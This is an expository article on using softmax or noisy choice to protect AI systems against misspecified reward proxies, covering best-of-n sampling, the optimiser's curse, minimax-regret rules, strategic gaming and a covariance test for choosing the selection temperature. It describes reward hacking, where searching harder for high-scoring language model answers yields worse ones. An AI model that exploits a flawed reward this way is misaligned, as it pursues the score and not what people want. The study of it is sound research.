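# Noisy choice as protection against misspecified preferences in AI systems

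## Utilities, errors and random choice: the basic models

In AI design, noisy choice means selecting among options at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be selected, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Psychologists and economists have used models of noisy choice for about a century to describe how people choose. Engineers now use the same formulas to control how hard an AI system pursues a score. One reason is that the score may be wrong, and a system that always takes the top option will take it even when that option's score is too high.

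In a simple case, a language model generates several candidate answers to a question, a second program scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of candidates. According to *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), the scorer may be a majority vote, a verifier that checks the work, or a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. To build a reward model, developers have people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, then fit a function that tends to give the preferred answers higher scores (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026).

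### True utility and proxy utility

The true utility of an option, V, is how good it is by the standard that should count. The proxy utility, U, is the score the system uses. For an answer to a medical question, V might be how much the answer helps the patient, while U might rise with a confident tone because the people who compared the training answers preferred confident ones.

Misspecification is any difference between U and V that can change which option looks best. If U equals 2V + 3 for every option, for example, U is not misspecified, because U and V rank all options alike and the top-scoring option is also the best one. Problems arise when U overstates the value of a mediocre option enough to rank it above a better one.

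*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the mismatch by the selection error, the probability that the proxy ranks the worse of two texts higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0 and a coin flip has 0.5. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) instead uses the correlation between U and V. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, best-of-n delivers exactly ρ times the improvement in V that a perfect scorer would deliver, whatever n is. In that model, a poor proxy wastes effort but never does harm. This result depends on well-behaved errors. In a synthetic test from the same paper, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only about 0.32 of a perfect verifier's value at 4,096 candidates. More search can also do harm. In experiments reported in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), average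 true reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the search keeps finding answers with higher scores but past some point those answers are worse.

An average such as a correlation or a selection error therefore does not show which options have the errors. This matters a great deal for a system that always takes the top-scoring option, because errors among low-scoring options hardly affect its choices, while a single large overestimate can determine all of them.

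### Argmax and softmax

Argmax is the rule that always takes the option with the highest U. Softmax choice, also called logit choice, is the standard random alternative. It starts from a baseline distribution b, the probabilities with which the options would come up before anyone consults U. The baseline might be the behaviour of people doing the same task, or the output of a language model before any tuning. Softmax then gives option i the probability

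P(i) = b(i) exp(λU(i)) / Σⱼ b(j) exp(λU(j)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is the selection inverse temperature, and it sets how sharply the choice follows U. (Temperature itself is 1/λ, so a hot system is a random one.)

Option A has utility U = 1 and option B has U = 0. The table gives the probability of choosing A when the baseline picks A with probability 1/2 and when it picks A with probability 1/5.

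| λ | Baseline 50% A | Baseline 20% A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0, the score has no influence and the choice probabilities equal the baseline. At infinite λ, the rule is argmax, provided the baseline gives the top option a nonzero probability, because an option with baseline probability zero is never chosen. At values in between, both the score and the baseline affect the choice. With the skewed baseline and λ = 1, B is still more likely to be chosen even though A scores higher, and A becomes more likely than B only when λ exceeds about 1.39.

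Under this formula, the odds of A against B are the baseline odds times exp(λ(U(A) − U(B))), so only the difference in score matters and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. An older rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied in the 1950s, makes probabilities proportional to the utilities themselves. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), adding a constant to the payoffs changes all of that rule's probabilities. Adding 10 to payoffs of 2 and 1, for example, lowers the better option's probability from two-thirds to just over half. Softmax is still sensitive to multiplication, since doubling every U has the same effect as doubling λ. A proxy of 2V + 3 is therefore harmless under argmax but makes softmax twice as sharp as the same λ applied to V, so λ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the score.

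A language model has too many possible answers for a system to compute the softmax formula over all of them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n candidates from the baseline, then picking one by softmax on their scores. The gap between the result and the full formula shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When λ is infinite, the procedure is ordinary best-of-n.

The same work illustrates its results with three possible outputs whose baseline probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the rarest output scores best. The baseline's average score is 0.086. Softmax with λ = 5 raises the rarest output's probability from 5% to 70% and the average score to 0.60. Argmax always picks that output and scores 0.820. Best-of-n with five candidates changes the baseline much less than argmax over all three outputs, because the rarest output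 appears among five draws only 23% of the time.

The usual measure of how far each rule moves from the baseline is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P, it is the sum over options of P(i) × log(P(i)/b(i)), which is zero when P and b agree and grows as P puts weight on options that were rare under b. In the example it is 0 for the baseline, 1.54 for softmax with λ = 5, and 3.00 for argmax, which is the logarithm of 1/0.05.

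KL divergence also explains why softmax has the form it has. Suppose a designer wants a high average U but charges a price of 1/λ for each unit of KL divergence from the baseline. Write Z for the denominator of the softmax formula and P* for the softmax distribution. A line of algebra shows that for any distribution P,

average U − (1/λ) KL(P, b) = (1/λ) [log Z − KL(P, P*)].

Only the last term depends on P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P is P*. So no rule at the same distance from the baseline has a higher average score than softmax. Zeng and colleagues present this as one of the foundations of current methods for tuning language models. However, the guarantee applies only to U, not to V.

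### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential formula has a second and older derivation, in which nobody sets out to randomise. In a random utility model the chooser maximises, but what it maximises is utility plus a random term. Write u(i) for the chooser's utility from option i, and suppose it takes the option with the largest value of

u(i) + ε(i)/β,

where the ε terms are independent random draws and β sets how small the noise is. Now let each ε follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

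Option i wins if every rival j has ε(j) < ε(i) + β(u(i) − u(j)). Fix ε(i) at some value x. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all rivals fall short is a product of Gumbel probabilities, and the product collapses into a single exponential:

exp(−e^(−x) × Σ exp(β(u(j) − u(i)))), summing over the rivals j.

Next, multiply this by the density of ε(i) at x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). That adds one more term to the sum, the term for i itself, which equals 1. Call the completed sum S. What remains is to add up e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) over all x, and substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(βu(i)) gives

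P(i) = exp(βu(i)) / Σⱼ exp(βu(j)).

This is softmax with an even baseline and β in place of λ. An uneven baseline only requires adding log b(i) to βu(i) before drawing the noise.

Normal noise gives a different formula, called probit, which has no similarly simple expression for more than two options. Convenience was one reason logit spread, but *Decomposable Stochastic Choice* (Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2023) offers a better reason to use it. Suppose someone chooses one of three shirts and one of two breakfast cereals. They face six combined options, but the two decisions are unrelated, so a sensible model should give the same answer whether the analyst treats them together or separately. Under mild further assumptions, logit is the only rule that meets this requirement. It does so because exp(β(shirt + cereal)) is the product of one factor for the shirt and one for the cereal.

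Logit also has a known weakness, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what other options are available. If a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, logit predicts that adding an otherwise identical blue bus will reduce the car's share to a third. Economists have objected to this since Gerard Debreu raised a similar case in 1960. The problem also matters for an AI system choosing among sampled answers, because five near-copies of one answer each get their own share of the probability.

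### Noisy choosers who expect noise

When several choosers affect one another, each must also take account of the others' noise. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) introduced the standard model and fitted it to data from a range of experiments. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily, chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and holds correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action. This equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that the choice probabilities produce expected payoffs that in turn produce the same choice probabilities. Goeree and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 5 if the other cooperates and by 4 if the other defects. Perfect maximisers never cooperate. With logit noise at β = 0.4, each player cooperates between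 15 and 16% of the time and expects the other to do the same. As β grows, that figure falls to zero, and in general the logit version of QRE approaches Nash equilibria, the ordinary noiseless kind.

### Three readings of the noise

The logit formula describes how often a person picks each option, but not why their choices vary. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) sets out three explanations that economists have given.

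One answer is that the person makes errors. They have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them, for example because they are in a hurry or because two options are hard to tell apart. If so, the noise only makes the person worse off, and an assistant that knew their utilities would help them by removing it.

Another answer is that the person's tastes or circumstances change in ways the observer cannot see. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz give the example of a shirt colour that looks random to an analyst who does not know that it is St. Patrick's Day. Each choice is right for its occasion, so an assistant that removes the variation ignores real differences in what the person wants. But copying the variation at random does not help. Suppose a person wants A on 73% of days and B on the rest, and the assistant cannot tell which day it is. Always supplying A satisfies the person 73% of the time.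 Supplying A on a random 73% of days, and B on the others, satisfies them only about 61% of the time, because the assistant's choices are unrelated to what the person wants that day. Under the hidden-taste reading, the assistant should keep the variation in its model of the person and find out what causes it, by asking if necessary.

The remaining answer is that people randomise on purpose. In an experiment that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked subjects the same question three times in a row, told them it was being repeated, and still got differing answers. Most of the subjects later reported doing this deliberately. In another experiment, people could keep €7.50 and leave a stranger nothing, take €5 each, or let a lottery decide between the two, and about a third chose the lottery. Such a person prefers the mixture to either option alone, so an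 assistant that removes the randomness makes them worse off by their own standards. This preference departs from expected utility theory, in which the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes, so mixing can never be better than the best prize.

Data can sometimes distinguish these accounts. Random utility implies that removing an option from the menu never makes people choose a remaining option less often. This can happen when people mix deliberately, because two options may be attractive only as a pair, each hedging the other. Error and hidden taste are harder to distinguish. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, proved that their equilibrium of noisy players is equivalent to one in which payoffs carry random disturbances, so players who respond perfectly to payoffs only they can see can look like players who make mistakes.

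### Two temperatures

A designer adds noise to an AI system's choices because they suspect that U misstates V. None of these accounts includes that motive, which can apply even if the system makes no errors, has stable preferences and does not prefer lotteries. The same exponential formula therefore needs two different symbols for its temperature.

The designer chooses the selection inverse temperature λ, can change it later, and should judge it by its results. The chooser's inverse temperature β describes how closely an observed person or model follows their own utility, and the analyst has to estimate it from their choices.

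Both can appear in a single system. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers a utility gap of 1 and builds that gap into U. With λ = 1 and an even baseline, the system would then give A 73% of the time, reproducing the raters' inconsistency, while argmax would give A every time. Which is better depends on how U relates to V. The raters' β does not determine which is better, and there is no general reason for λ and β to be equal.

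Published papers use β and λ differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Goeree and colleagues write λ for what is β here. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, λ is a temperature, so a large value means more randomness, and Zeng and colleagues use β in the same way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), which applies soft selection to robot control, β corresponds to the λ used here.

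We judge a choice rule by the expected true utility it produces, which is the sum over options of P(i) × V(i). Argmax puts all the probability on the option with the highest U. Softmax moves some of it to options with lower U, which may or may not have higher V. The question is whether, for a given U, a random rule produces higher expected V than argmax.

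## Can randomising ever beat the best single option?

### The averaging argument

A designer who knows enough about the options cannot gain by randomising. Suppose the designer has some evidence about them: their scores U, and anything else that bears on how good they are. Write m(i) for the expected true utility of option i given that evidence. A rule that picks option i with probability P(i) then has an expected true utility of

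Σᵢ P(i) m(i).

A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the options' m values, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. Always taking the option with the highest m is therefore at least as good as any lottery. If A has an m of 10 and B has an m of 6, picking A 88% of the time and B otherwise yields 9.52 on average, which is 0.48 less than always picking A, with no offsetting benefit. Randomising avoids such a loss only when every option in the lottery is tied for the highest m.

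In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) describes a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. Once the driver puts a probability on getting caught, either stopping or driving through has the higher expected utility, and tossing a coin only mixes the better choice with the worse one. More generally, Icard states that randomising cannot help whenever the value of a mixture is no greater than the average value of its parts, and expected utility always meets that condition.

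Anyone who recommends noise therefore has to reject one of the argument's premises. These are that the designer can work out m and act on it, that the aim is a high average V, that V does not depend on which rule the designer adopts, and that the chooser could carry out any of the fixed rules in the lottery.

Even if all these premises hold, the argument supports argmax on m, not argmax on U. If U ranks a bad option first, softmax on U may well do better than argmax on U, because it sometimes picks something else. But some single option will do at least as well as softmax, so the designer would do better still by finding it.

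### The optimiser's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options. If all three are worth 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decider who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about 2 with 30 options. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, as the corrected figures for three options show.

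| Distance between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The decider is disappointed because it expected too much, and correcting that expectation need not change which option it should choose. Softmax would reduce the disappointment here, because it sometimes picks options with lower estimates, which are less inflated, but it would also pick the best option less often.

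Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates and then maximise. The online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their procedure at length. The decider starts with a prior, meaning a view of how good such options usually are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the error in U is normal with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

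μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (U − μ).

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the correction pulls every score towards μ, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable. If all the options share the same prior and error variance, the fraction is the same for all of them and the ranking does not change, so argmax on the raw scores is still the right rule despite the curse.

The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, option A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and option B scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The corrected estimates are 0.75 for A and 1 for B, so the decider should pick B every time. Unequal errors seem likely in practice. A reward model may have been trained on thousands of comparisons between ordinary answers but very few involving unusual ones, and a search over many candidates will find unusual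 ones.

### When nobody can compute the correction

A reader of that essay gave an example showing how much noise can achieve compared with a proper correction. Ten boxes contain gold coins, each marked with an estimate of how many. One box is marked 50, which is exact. For each of the other nine, the mark is the true number plus the difference between two 20-sided dice rolls. Those boxes are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each actually contains 45 coins.

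Argmax on the marks selects the box marked 60, which contains 45 coins. Picking a box completely at random yields 45.5 on average, so noise beats argmax here. But someone who knows about the dice can do much better. The nine unreliable marks average 48.6, and their spread is about what the dice alone would produce, so the sensible correction moves the 60 most of the way back to 48.6. That puts it below the box that certainly contains 50. Maximising after this correction yields five more coins than argmax on the raw marks, while softmax on the raw marks, starting from an even baseline, yields about half a coin more at the best temperature.

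Some designers cannot make the correction. A developer who uses somebody else's reward model may see a score for each answer but no error variance, and may have no basis for a prior. If the developer can adjust only λ, there may be no setting at which the system is certain to take the best option, and the averaging argument no longer rules out an intermediate setting being best. Whether lowering λ helps then depends on the covariance between U and V among the options the system is choosing.

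Icard accepts this as a legitimate reason to randomise. Thinking takes time and effort, and a decision may be due before the decider has formed a sensible prior. The procedure that looks best may then be a random one. But this justification is modest, because it no longer holds once the decider learns more. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for any randomised method there is a non-randomised one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought.

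The same disagreement came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *We can do better than argmax* (2022), Gavin and Jan criticised the habit of ranking causes and sending everyone to the top one. They argued that it crowds people into a single field, leaves nothing for exploration, and makes people switch back and forth whenever two causes are nearly tied. They proposed that the community use something like softmax instead, starting at a high temperature and lowering the temperature as it learns. They also mentioned the optimiser's curse. If the top estimate is inflated, a softer rule at least does not neglect the option that is really best.

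A reader objected that the post hardly compared softmax with a well-informed argmax, which would account for crowding, personal fit and the value of learning, and which remains optimal in theory. The reader said a principled case for softmax would need proof that it is at least approximately optimal. The authors had already conceded in an appendix that an ideal argmax would capture all of these benefits. They replied that real people are bounded agents who cannot carry out the ideal version, and that maximising directly over actions works badly for them. They added that one can always defend argmax by applying it to ways of choosing instead of to actions, but that this does not show which way of choosing is best.

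The reader's objection holds for an agent that can do the calculation, and the reply holds for one that can't. But the reply supports only some departure from naive argmax, not softmax in particular or even the use of chance. Even exploration does not strictly require randomness. Icard points out that a diner who could foresee every possible sequence of meals would plan which dishes to try and in what order.

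### Spreading resources and randomising one choice

Much of Gavin and Jan's case concerns how to divide the people in a community among several causes, which is different from choosing one option at random. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, gives an example where the difference matters. A deadly new disease is spreading worldwide, and there are two treatments. One saves everyone who receives it and the other saves nobody. Experts give treatment b a 70% chance of being the one that works.

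If social welfare is proportional to the share of people who survive, everyone should receive b. If welfare is instead the square root of that share, losing everyone is much more than twice as bad as losing half. Giving b to everyone then has an expected welfare of 0.70. Giving b to 84% of people and a to the rest raises it to 0.76, because some people survive whichever treatment works. If the planner instead tosses one weighted coin for everyone, with an 84% chance of b and a 16% chance of a, expected welfare falls to 0.64.

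The coin toss is a lottery over two options, so the averaging argument applies to it. Splitting the population is a third option, which can be better than either of the other two. Manski makes the same distinction in a footnote, saying that a rule that treats a fixed fraction of the population is not a mixed strategy in the decision-theory sense, even though chance decides who is in which group.

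An AI system can be in either position. A language model that draws a separate answer for each of a million users is close to splitting the population, and if its top-ranked answer is wrong, at least some users will receive another one. A system that takes a single irreversible action is tossing the coin. Even for the language model, varying the answers helps only if harm rises more than proportionally with the number of people who get the wrong one. Otherwise, expected welfare is again a plain average, and the model should give everyone the answer with the highest m.

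### Guarding against the worst case

Some designers may not want to assign probabilities to the ways U could be wrong, and may prefer a rule that limits how badly things can turn out. One such rule minimises the maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the option the decider would have chosen knowing the truth.

Suppose a new treatment changes a patient's welfare by between −3 and +6, relative to doing nothing, and the decider has no idea where in that range the effect lies. The decider treats with probability p. If the effect is −3, treating is a mistake, and the expected regret is 3p. If the effect is +6, not treating is a mistake, and the expected regret is 6(1 − p). Effects in between produce smaller regrets. As p rises, 3p grows and 6(1 − p) shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3.

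| Rule | Regret if the effect is −3 | Regret if the effect is +6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always treat | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Treat with probability 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Manski's formula for a linear welfare function gives the same answer, 6/9, which is the best possible gain divided by the width of the range. Manski also proves that when there are two treatments and either could turn out better, the minimax-regret rule almost always assigns a positive share to both. With three or more treatments this can fail, because one of them may already behave like a mixture of the others.

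Randomising does not beat the best single option under every cautious criterion. A decider who maximises the worst-case outcome, instead of minimising regret, would never treat, because doing nothing guarantees 0 and any chance of treatment risks a loss.

The guarantee also usually means higher expected regret for anyone who does have beliefs about the effect. If the two extreme effects are equally likely, always treating has an expected regret of 1.5, and treating with probability 2/3 has an expected regret of 2. The mixture does as well as the best single option only if +6 has a probability of exactly one-third, in which case treating and not treating are equally good. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, explains why such a probability exists. The minimax-regret rule is the decider's equilibrium strategy in an imaginary game against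 an opponent, called Nature, who picks the effect to cause as much regret as possible. In this example, Nature's equilibrium strategy is to pick +6 one-third of the time.

Randomising helps in that game only if Nature must choose an effect before anyone sees the result of the decider's draw. If Nature could wait, it would answer "treat" with −3 and "don't treat" with +6, and expected regret would be (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 6) = 4, which is worse than always treating. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed error in an AI system's score, because the error was there before the system drew its random number. It fails if someone can watch what the system does and then exploit it.

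A further difficulty is that the figure of 2 is an average over draws. If the draw comes up "don't treat", the decider faces a possible regret of 6 and, by the same criterion, has good reason to draw again. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, surveys attempts to justify choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to do so without accepting some awkward consequences. Splitting a large population avoids the incentive to redraw. If two-thirds of patients receive the treatment, the average regret per patient is 2 whichever extreme is true, and it does not depend on a draw.

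Stoye's results also help separate two kinds of error in a proxy. Error from a small sample goes away with more data, but error from people or situations the data do not cover remains however much more data of the same kind is collected. In Stoye's model, a decider tests two treatments on part of a population. If the sample represents the whole population, the minimax-regret rule is to choose the treatment that did better and toss a coin only if they tie exactly. If half of the population could never have been in the sample, and the new treatment succeeds for 60% of subjects and the old one for 40%, the rule assigns the new one with a probability of only 0.6. A larger sample with the same success rates would not change that figure. When the uncovered share is small enough for the given sample size, the rule is again to choose the treatment that did better.

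Under this criterion, then, a systematic gap between U and V may be a reason to add noise, but ordinary sampling error is not. That conclusion depends on how the decider measures regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) penalises the square of regret, which gives large regrets more weight, and finds that the best rule is then fractional even when sampling error is the only problem. In one example, the rule treats 54% of the population, but 46% if a single outcome in the data changes. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), earlier work on average regret with incomplete data had found that some optimal rules were fractional and others were not. Other worst cases lead to other random rules, and softmax is optimal for one in which an adversary chooses the errors in U.

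### When others can predict the rule

In the averaging argument, m(i) stays fixed while the designer varies P. If other people respond to the rule, m depends on P, and expected true utility is no longer a simple average.

Penalty kicks are the standard example. Suppose a kick scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and is saved otherwise, and the goalkeeper has learned how often the kicker goes left. A kicker who always goes left never scores. A kicker who goes left with probability p scores with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so the best choice is p = 1/2. As with Nature, the goalkeeper may know the probabilities but, before diving, must not know which side the kicker has drawn.

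The advantage of randomising lasts only as long as the opponent can predict the player's choices. A kicker who believes the goalkeeper dives right 60% of the time should always go left, and can expect to score 60% of the time instead of 50%. Icard describes an experiment in which people played a game of this kind for money. Most behaved almost randomly, but a few did as well or better with simple fixed patterns that exploited regularities in the other player's choices.

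People who want a good score from an assessor are in a similar position to the goalkeeper. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who pays a worker for performance on two tasks and needs effort on both. Only the worker knows which task is easier. If the pay formula is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each rewarding a different task more heavily, and the worker has to decide where to put effort before learning which one applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks as insurance.

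Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. More recently, two researchers found that English hospitals were gaming the health service's published targets, and recommended more randomness in how it assesses them.

Random formulas also impose risk on the worker, who must be paid more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some public formula does better than random ones if the worker has no private information, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer does not care much about balance between the tasks. The need for risk aversion limits how useful this method could be for training AI systems. When pay is linear in performance, anyone who cares only about average pay will respond to the average of the two formulas,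 as if there were no randomness. A system trained to maximise its average reward is in the same position.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a case in which random rules work even when nobody is averse to risk. Half of a school's applicants are qualified and have a test score of 2. The other half are unqualified and have a score of 1, but can raise it to 2 at a cost of 0.5, where acceptance is worth 1. If the school accepts everyone with a 2 and nobody with a 1, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores and the school accepts everybody. It is then right half of the time, and no other fixed rule does better.

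Suppose instead that the school accepts every applicant with a 2 and half of those with a 1. Raising the score now improves an applicant's chances by only 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The school is right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If applicants couldn't manipulate their scores, randomising would have no advantage, since the school could accept the 2s, reject the 1s and be right every time.

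But the school has a reason to break its promise. Once the applicants have left their scores alone, the school would be most accurate if it rejected everyone with a 1. If applicants expect this, they will raise their scores after all. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the classifier can do better by abandoning the random rule after people have responded. They suggest making the scores themselves noisier, for instance by limiting what information the classifier receives, because it is easier to commit to not having information than to ignoring it.

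In these cases, the gap between U and V depends partly on how sharply the system's choices respond to U. A test score may be an excellent proxy until admission depends on it and applicants have a reason to game it. Adding noise to the choice can make the proxy more accurate by weakening that incentive, but it cannot reduce errors in the proxy that nobody is exploiting.

### Limited memory

Icard's main argument for randomness applies to an agent that can calculate perfectly but has little memory. It does not require an opponent or an unknown prior.

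Suppose the driver in the stop sign example will meet 35 signs. At each one there is a 10% chance that an officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Brake wear builds up, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, which has an expected cost of 27.1, but it requires the driver to keep count. A driver with no memory can follow only two fixed rules. Always stopping costs 28.1, and never stopping has an expected cost of 70. Driving through each sign with a probability of 10% has an expected cost of 27.4, which is lower than either.

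The averaging argument still holds, because it applies to a single lottery between "always stop" and "never stop". The driver instead makes a new draw at every sign, and so can reach combinations of stopping and skipping that neither rule produces. With enough memory, the driver could follow one of those combinations deliberately, and randomness would again be unnecessary.

Icard's other example is about learning. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely at the start. The agent's memory has only two states, so it can store only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200, and by 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly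 have produced a tails by then. The best random rule adds about a 3% chance, at each heads, of going back to guessing 99%. It stays right about 77% of the time however long the series continues. Picking a fixed two-state rule at random at the start could not match this, because every such rule ends up near chance.

Pigeons seem to behave similarly. In experiments that Icard reviews, birds received food for producing balanced sequences of left and right pecks. They learned a short repeating pattern when one was enough, but when the shortest perfect pattern was eight pecks long, almost all of them came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

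These examples give a reason to randomise even when the agent's utilities contain no errors, but only in systems that make many related decisions without a record of earlier ones. Where practical, the remedy is to keep a better record.

### When every user must gain

A system that serves many people with different tastes may aim for something other than the highest total across users. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that selects a short menu from a longer list, as a film or map service does. Each user then picks from the menu, sometimes by mistake. The algorithm has its own ranking of the items, with an adjustable amount of noise.

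Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm with the highest total welfare has no noise. The proof applies the averaging argument to menus. A noisy algorithm shows different menus with different probabilities, and its total welfare is the average over those menus, so always showing the best one is at least as good. Finding that menu is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The result also applies only to the best ranking. Song and colleagues note that if the ranking is far from what most users want, reducing the noise can make matters worse. A designer who has a faulty U and cannot replace it is in this situation.

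The conclusion changes if every type of user must do better with the algorithm than alone, a requirement that Song and colleagues call uplift. Suppose that 99% of users have one set of tastes and 1% have the opposite. The menu with the highest total welfare suits the majority and may leave the minority worse off than choosing from the full list. A little noise will occasionally put one of the minority's favourites on the menu. The minority gain a lot because they are likely to pick it, and the majority lose little because they are likely to ignore it. Song and colleagues prove that a noisier algorithm can achieve uplift where a more accurate one does not.

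The premise about the aim fails when the aim is to improve the welfare of the worst-off group, which is not an average over outcomes. A mixture can raise that welfare above what any single option achieves. If one item is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, either fixed choice leaves one of them with nothing, but a fair coin gives each an expected 0.5. One of them still gets nothing after the toss, so the benefit matters only to people who care about fair chances or who will face the same system many times.

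Requiring uplift lowers total welfare. In one set of simulations, the largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954. Song and colleagues also used about 5,000 people's sushi rankings to test three ways of choosing a menu. The menu with the highest total welfare benefited far fewer people than the other two at most levels of user accuracy. All three menus were fixed, so the test is evidence that uplift and total welfare conflict, but it doesn't show how well noise resolves that conflict.

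There are often better ways to resolve it than noise. If each user values only one item and the menu has room for all of those favourites, always showing them achieves uplift without randomness. If the system can identify a user's group, it can give each group its own best menu.

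## Testing whether a softer choice raises true utility

A designer who cannot correct U but can adjust λ needs to know whether to raise or lower it. Raising λ always raises the average score, but it may raise or lower expected true utility.

### The covariance test

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula, whose denominator is Z, gives

log P(i) = log b(i) + λU(i) − log Z.

Now raise λ slightly. The first term stays the same and the second grows at the rate U(i). The last term, log Z, grows at the rate E[U], the average score under the current probabilities. It follows that

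dP(i)/dλ = P(i) × (U(i) − E[U]).

Options that score above the current average gain probability, and options that score below it lose some. Multiplying by V(i) and adding up over the options gives

dE[V]/dλ = E[UV] − E[U] E[V] = Cov(U, V).

As λ increases, expected true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the current choice probabilities. A slightly sharper choice is therefore better when the covariance is positive, and a slightly softer one is better when it is negative. If the best λ is positive and finite, the covariance there must be zero, because otherwise a small change in λ would raise expected true utility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states this condition for soft best-of-n, and its HedgeTune algorithm searches for the λ that satisfies it.

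Replacing V with U turns the covariance into the variance of U, which is never negative. The average score therefore never falls as λ increases, so a designer cannot tell from the score that true utility has started to fall.

The covariance is also a sum over pairs of options:

Cov(U, V) = Σ P(i) P(j) (U(i) − U(j)) (V(i) − V(j)), counting each pair once.

Each pair of options adds to the sum if the proxy ranks it correctly and subtracts from the sum if it doesn't. A pair counts for more when the gaps are large and when both options are likely to be chosen. As λ rises, pairs with high scores get more of the weight. A proxy that ranks ordinary options well but the highest-scoring ones badly will therefore pass the test at a low λ and fail it at a high one.

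Best-of-n has a similar test. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom of the baseline to 1 at the top. If the scores have no ties, the winner's percentile has density n u^(n−1). The derivative of expected V with respect to n is then the covariance of the winner's V and log u.

A system usually chooses from many menus, such as the candidate answers to different questions, and softmax moves probability only within each menu. The designer should therefore compute the covariance for each menu and then average, because pooling all the answers can give the wrong sign. Suppose a hard question has two equally likely answers, with U of 1 and 2 and V of 1 and 0.8. An easy question also has two equally likely answers, with U of 5 and 6 and V of 5 and 4.8. The pooled covariance is 3.95, because both U and V are higher for the easy question. Within each question the covariance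 is −0.05, so raising λ makes the choices worse.

### An example with three answers

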